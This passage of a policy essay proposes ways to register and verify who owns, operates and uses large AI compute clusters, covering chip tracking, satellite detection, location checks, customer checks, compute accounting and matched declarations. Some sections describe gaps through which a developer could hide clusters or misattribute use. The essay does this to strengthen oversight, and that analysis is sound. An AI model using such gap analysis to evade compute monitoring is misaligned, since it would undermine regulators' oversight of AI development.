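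Britain requires both domestic and overseas companies to disclose their owners, on separate registers. In America, a special purpose vehicle formed in Delaware to own a data centre now has no federal duty to disclose its owners, but a foreign company that owns a data centre may have to. New York has had its own disclosure law for limited liability companies since January 2026, according to Global Law Experts' *Corporate Transparency in 2026*.

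### Privacy

In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened ownership registers to the public. The case came from Luxembourg, where a company director had argued that publication would expose him and his family to fraud, kidnapping and blackmail. The court held that public access, which let anyone copy and keep the details, seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, and went further than strictly necessary to fight money laundering. But it accepted that journalists and campaigners working on financial crime had a legitimate interest in seeing the details. Company Record's *The PSC Register at Ten* notes that access in the EU has since depended on showing such an interest.

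British ministers have made a similar argument about trusts, saying that most are family arrangements, often for children or vulnerable people. Advani and colleagues reply that a child who owns shares directly gets no general exemption, and that anyone at serious risk of violence or intimidation can already apply to have their details withheld. Fewer than thirty people on the overseas register seem to have needed this by 2023. Hiding every trust is hard to justify when the few people at risk could apply individually.

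Restricted access to a register can also be close to useless. TaxWatch's *The transparency registers that weren't* describes one whose users face a $25,000 fine for passing on what they learn.

Outsiders seem to have done most of the useful checking in Britain. Both evaluations of the register used published data and found tens of thousands of properties with hidden owners, while the official count of non-compliant ownership filings for 2025 was zero. A compute register would contain mostly company names, so personal privacy would matter less, but governments and companies would have security reasons for keeping it closed. If it were closed, the regulator would have to do the checking itself.

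### What carries over to compute

The definition of an owner matters most. A British-style register of data centres would list the shareholders of Indosat, the Indonesian company that rents chips to INF Tech, but not INF Tech, because an ordinary customer does not count as controlling its supplier. A compute register has to record who controls the chips themselves.

A register of AI compute would also need to treat benefit and control differently. Advani and colleagues counted 1,800 companies as failing because they named only people with control, and the researchers wanted to know who got the money. A regulator worried about a training run would usually be satisfied with the names of the people in control, and would have less use for a list of passive investors.

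Shareholding thresholds would work badly for AI compute. Meta owns 20 per cent of the venture that will lease it the whole Hyperion campus, so under a 25 per cent test the venture would name Meta only if it decided that Meta had significant influence or control. Meta would easily meet a threshold based on how much computing capacity a party can use.

Identity checks would help with shell companies like Janford Realtor, but not with large developers, whose identities nobody doubts. It is uncertain what the developers' contracts let them do, and British verifiers have been weakest on that kind of question.

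A house in Kensington looks the same whoever benefits from it, and may stand empty. A big compute cluster is easier to investigate, because an official can question the chip maker that sold the hardware, the company that supplies the electricity and the operator that assigns the work. But compute has no public equivalent of the Land Registry's list, so the regulator would have to build one from such sources before it could find the companies that had never filed.

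The penalties would differ too. A ban on selling chips would be a weak threat, because chips lose value quickly and many owners intend to use them until they are obsolete. But those owners will want new chips within a few years, so a regulator that can block deliveries has more leverage over them than Companies House has over a family that owns a house.

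## Ways to check who controls declared compute

A regulator that wanted its own list of computing clusters could start at the factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Officials could record each chip as it left the factory and require every seller to report the next buyer. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect such tracking to work even if governments wanted to monitor quite small clusters, because it follows each chip individually.

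Tracking would prevent most omissions among new chips and would show who bought each one. It would not catch misattribution, because an owner can rent out a chip without selling it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify. Most of the work so far has gone into finding the chip, which lets a regulator correct an omission, but correcting a misattribution requires finding the user.

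### Chips with a known owner

Chips that manufacturers have already sold are harder to list. Using Epoch AI's figures, Koopmanschap and Barten calculated that about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 per cent, had a known corporate owner. They call the units chips, but they almost certainly counted H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI estimates that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world total.

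That left 4.5 million chips. About 1.12 million of these belonged to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counts as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten thought much of this remainder was traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, since nobody could hide more chips than were missing. A cluster that large would require one party to have gathered nearly all the missing chips in one place.

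The bound is weaker than it sounds because the million is a judgement rather than a count, and the 15.7 million rests on estimated shares of manufacturers' sales. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, those estimates did not model smuggling into China, so the totals for other owners must still include the smuggled chips.

The bound also covers only chips with no known owner. A company that owns millions of chips could leave a data centre out of its declaration without changing the 15.7 million figure. Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of the world total, about 3 million H100-equivalents, to particular buildings. At least 12.7 million therefore had a known owner but no building on Epoch AI's list. Most of these are probably in ordinary data centres, since Epoch AI was looking only for very large ones.

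Even perfect tracing would identify only a chip's owner, who may not be its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that it "tracks ownership, not usage". Most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use are among the 15.7 million, but they are listed under other companies' names.

Sales records are most useful for checking what companies declare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, should have to declare them. Officials would then compare the declarations with several years of records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. Researchers used much the same method to find companies missing from Britain's register of overseas owners.

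No such agreement exists, but investigators already use sales records in individual cases, as the Commerce Department did when it asked Nvidia about Megaspeed. Outsiders can do some of this too. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) mapped several routes by which restricted chips reach China, along with the corporate ownership behind a $4.6 billion chip importer.

### Finding the buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives several reasons for regulators to concentrate on chips rather than data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so data centres too small to stand out may matter when they work together. Most data centres have little to do with AI, which accounted for less than a fifth of all data-centre electricity when the paper was written. Some house classified government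 networks, and few governments would want foreign inspectors there. By contrast, fewer than twenty factories matter for making AI chips.

Scher and Thiergart still recommend watching both. They were mainly considering rival governments checking on each other, and they accept that watching only data centres may be enough when a government regulates its own companies.

Satellites work well for detecting large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

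Electricity records can narrow the search. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for officials to visit. For sites above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate was 10,000 to 30,000.

These methods can reveal an omission, but not who the tenant is. Colossus 1 would have looked the same from above before and after SpaceX rented it to Anthropic.

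Inspectors could enter a data center, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately, because it requires access but no new technology. American export officials already carry out some checks abroad, according to an interview in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*. But counting chips would not reveal a tenant like INF Tech, so inspectors also need the right to read customer contracts.

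### Checking location from a distance

Officials could also check a chip's location remotely. A server in a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, the speed of light then limits how far away the chip can be. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply after 15 milliseconds. The signal had to go there and back, so the chip is at most

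(300,000 km per second × 0.015 seconds) ÷ 2 = 2,250 km

away. It cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km from Singapore. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta would pass this test, although the company using them is based in Shanghai.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's CSET in September 2026, concluded that such a system would be affordable, though not cheap. The researchers expected it to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but warned that its shortcomings had received too little attention. One of them told Tavenner that they had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. The researchers would still send inspectors to follow up leads.

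IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years, much less than CSET's wording suggests. CSET's researchers had a bigger system in mind, with independently run servers and follow-up inspections, which may explain the difference.

They also want a single body to track where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. This would fix one weakness of sales records, which can go out of date as soon as the buyer resells the chips. But the body would have had nothing to update when SpaceX rented out Colossus 1, because the chips stayed where they were.

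Technology for identifying chips is still developing. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel recognise individual chips by their physical characteristics instead of a stored digital key. Their method was up to 100 per cent accurate, but only in small-scale tests.

The Chip Security Act, which is still a bill, would require location checks for exported chips. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Act was likely to be added to the Senate's annual defence bill. Rehman (2026) wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that negotiations were continuing in mid-November, and expected a final text in December. The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections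 are.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

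An amendment on the website of the House Rules Committee (2026) would apply the requirement to chips that companies export to a foreign country or transfer within one, so it would not cover the chips at Colossus 1 and the Indiana campus. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate's version would let the Commerce Department keep records of where exported chips are and "who has them". That phrase is as unclear as "possess" in the American order of 2023, because for the chips in Jakarta it could mean Indosat, which holds them, or INF Tech, which has the use of them.

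### Asking the cloud company

The simplest and most direct check on misattribution is to ask a cloud company who is using the chips it rents out. Under know-your-customer rules, like those that banks follow, the company would have to identify each large customer and the people or companies behind it. This check gets surprisingly little attention. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven included a register of chip locations, but only two included customer checks by compute providers.

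Perhaps this is because the proposals are mainly about stopping dangerous training. If inspectors can see what every chip is doing, it may matter less who is paying. But a government that cannot see what the chips are doing needs to know whom to question.

Some of this is already law, but the American rule of November 2026 covers only customers' links to China and other restricted countries. It does not require Amazon to tell anyone how much compute Anthropic rents in Indiana.

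Customer checks cannot reveal a data centre that the regulator does not know about. They may also miss the actual users if the customer is a reseller, so the cloud company should have to ask whether anyone else will use the capacity.

### Records of what the chips did

A data centre could also record each large job, including when it ran, how many chips it used and which customer ordered it. Scher and Thiergart describe a version of this called compute accounting, in which the data centre accounts for enough of its chips' time to show that the rest was not enough for a forbidden training run.

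For example, 100,000 H100s provide

100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours

in ninety days. At 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed, an H100 would need about 70 million chip-hours for a run of 10^26 operations. If the data centre can prove what it did with 160 million chip-hours, only 56 million are left, which is too few. An official would want a bigger margin than this, because a run might be more efficient or also use chips elsewhere.

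Somebody could test the records by repeating a sample of the jobs on a separate cluster and comparing the results. Both sides would have to trust that cluster with the developer's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call a "tall order". Repeating a job also does not show who ordered it. That has to come from the customer's account, but somebody else may be using the account, as UK Biobank learned.

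Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine several such methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months. They describe six layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

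A complete version of any layer could in principle verify compliance alone, and several together would cover each other's weaknesses. But Baker and colleagues do not expect the technical layers to be secure until researchers solve a long list of engineering problems. The layers that rely on people are closer to ready, although nobody knows how well they would work.

Baker and colleagues want to find hidden data centres, which are omissions, and to check that known data centres account for all their work. They are less concerned with who ordered the work, though an interviewer could easily ask about that.

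### Auditors and whistleblowers

An outside auditor could catch misattribution by reading leases, invoices and customer contracts. Financial auditors already do similar work, as when PwC examined who controlled the Colossus chips. But in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, "auditing" means checking a declared training run. Auditing contracts to see who controls the compute seems to have had much less attention.

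Auditors normally start from a company's own records, so they may miss a cluster that those records omit. An employee, such as a data-centre technician or an accountant, might know about the cluster and could reveal either kind of error.

The Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May 2026, but the bill still had to pass the House. Its sponsor, Mike Rounds, said it would reward people with credible information about illegal actions (Senator Warner's office, 2026). They could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026).

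A reward like this gives people a reason to report smuggling, but not to report a lawful rental. Indosat would not have been fined for renting chips to INF Tech in 2025, so a whistleblower would have earned nothing. Rewards could help a compute register only if the law made false or missing declarations an offence.

### A developer that uses one million H100-equivalents

Suppose Larkfield, an invented American developer, uses one million H100-equivalents. It owns 150,000 of them in Texas and rents 500,000 in Virginia from Harrow, an American cloud company. A special purpose vehicle owns another 200,000 in Ohio and leases them all to Larkfield. The last 150,000 are in Norway. Fjordvik, a Norwegian company, owns them and rents them to Harrow, which passes them on to Larkfield.

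The table compares three records. In the matched reports, providers declare their large customers, customers declare their providers, and both use the same reference number for each cluster.

| Compute that Larkfield uses | Ownership register | Location register | Matched reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 it owns | Larkfield | Texas | Larkfield owns and uses it |
| 500,000 it rents | Harrow | Virginia | Harrow owns it; Larkfield uses it |
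| 200,000 it leases | The special purpose vehicle | Ohio | The vehicle owns it; Larkfield uses it |
| 150,000 it uses abroad | Fjordvik, if the register covers foreign owners | Norway, if the register covers foreign sites | Fjordvik owns it; Harrow passes it on; Larkfield uses it |
| **Total under Larkfield's name** | **150,000** | **None** | **1,000,000** |

The ownership register could be accurate and still show only 15 per cent of the chips Larkfield uses. For an official who wants to know who directs the work, the other 850,000 chips are listed under the wrong name, or some are missing if the register leaves out foreign owners. The location register might include every chip, but Larkfield's name would not appear in it.

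Matched reports make some errors easy to spot. If Larkfield declared 500,000 H100-equivalents in Virginia and Harrow declared 300,000, an official could ask both about the difference. The chancery similarly sent the writ *que plura* to ask about missing land.

But if neither company declared the Virginia cluster, officials would have nothing to compare and would need sales or electricity records to find it. If both copied the number from their contract, the match would confirm the contract but not how much Larkfield had used. The Norwegian entry is weaker still, because Fjordvik might have no duty to report to American officials, who would then have only Harrow's word for who owned the chips.

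### Avoiding double counting

Suppose every company declared all the compute that it owned, rented or passed on, and an official added up the declarations.

| Company | Declared H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Larkfield | 1,000,000 |
| Harrow | 650,000 |
| The special purpose vehicle | 200,000 |
| Fjordvik | 150,000 |
| **Total** | **2,000,000** |

The total is twice the real figure, although every declaration is correct. As with the Indiana campus, the official can fix this by keeping a single entry for each cluster, which records its capacity once and lists the owner, operator, reseller and user in separate fields. The official then adds up capacity by cluster rather than by company.

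Another check for shared clusters is whether the customers' declared use and the idle capacity add up to the site's total. Suppose Harrow's site in Virginia has 600,000 H100-equivalents. If Larkfield uses 500,000, other customers use 80,000 and 20,000 are idle, the figures match. If the customers' declarations came to 650,000, at least one would be wrong, or they would cover different periods.

A declaration should give both the average and the peak compute each customer used during the quarter, because customers come and go. A developer that uses 200,000 H100-equivalents for half of the quarter and none for the rest averages 100,000. The average is the right number for checking that the customers' shares fit within the cluster, but the peak shows that the developer could have trained a model on all 200,000 at once.

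### What a declaration should ask

The following questions are inferred from the cases of Indosat, Colossus 1 and the other arrangements, and do not come from any published proposal. They would apply to any company that owns, runs, rents or passes on more than a set amount of compute, wherever the chips are.

1. Which clusters do you own, run, rent or pass on, where are they, and how large are they?
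2. Who has title to the chips, and who could take them back if someone stopped paying?
3. Who operates the machines, and who can cut off access to them?
4. Who decides what runs on them, for what share of the capacity, and until when?
5. From whom do you get this capacity, and to whom do you pass any of it on?
6. Who can end the arrangement, and with how much notice?
7. Who used the capacity in the last quarter, what were their average and peak use, and was it mainly for training models, running finished ones or something else?
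8. Which of these answers do you not know, and who might know them?

A company that owned no chips would still have to report the compute it used. OpenAI, for example, would have had to report about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A company that declared nothing would be stating that it neither owned nor used a large cluster, which is much more informative than stating only that it owned none.

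Larkfield would say that it decides what the chips in the Norwegian cluster do and that it gets them from Harrow. It might not know who owns them, which would be acceptable if it named Harrow as the company to ask. Harrow would then name Fjordvik.

The answer about notice shows how secure a developer's control is. If the form recorded only the end date, Anthropic's control of Colossus 1 would look much more secure than it is.

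The answers would not give a regulator any power over Larkfield. Henry VII's officials could know who benefited from a manor and still collect nothing, so a law would have to set separate duties for the owner, the operator and the user.

### Cost, secrecy and security

Declarations and customer checks should be fairly cheap for large companies. Cloud companies already measure what they rent out to charge for it, and developers know what they pay for. Smaller providers would find them harder. Scher and colleagues' threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would cover many universities and small businesses. A register meant to show who controls the largest clusters could set a much higher threshold.

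Trade secrets are a bigger problem. Harrow's customer list would be valuable to other cloud companies, and a rival that saw a sudden rise in Larkfield's use could infer that Larkfield was training a new model. Records of individual jobs would reveal far more. A regulator could keep the customer lists confidential, ask only for broad types of work, and let auditors see the details on the company's premises.

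Publishing the official total for each developer would probably do less harm, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) already gives estimates for the largest developers. It would also let outsiders check the regulator's figures.

A complete list of sites and operators would also help spies and saboteurs. The regulator could store exact addresses separately from the rest of the register and let only a few officials combine them. Timed signals reveal less, since they show roughly how far away a chip is but not what it is processing.

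Nvidia says it wants no "backdoors", "kill switches" or "spyware" in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, replies that nothing in the bill's text requires a kill switch. That answers only part of the objection, because software that reports a chip's location still has to be secure.

Baker and colleagues worry that verification could leak sensitive information and concentrate power. They suggest that when a system can stop chips as well as monitor them, several parties should have to approve any shutdown. A register of declarations is less likely to concentrate power, because nobody can use it to switch off a data centre.

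Governments could therefore begin with matched reports and customer checks, and test them against sales records and occasional inspections. These measures need new legal duties but hardly any new technology. Proving what a chip computed without exposing the developer's secrets is harder, and most of the tools for it are not ready.
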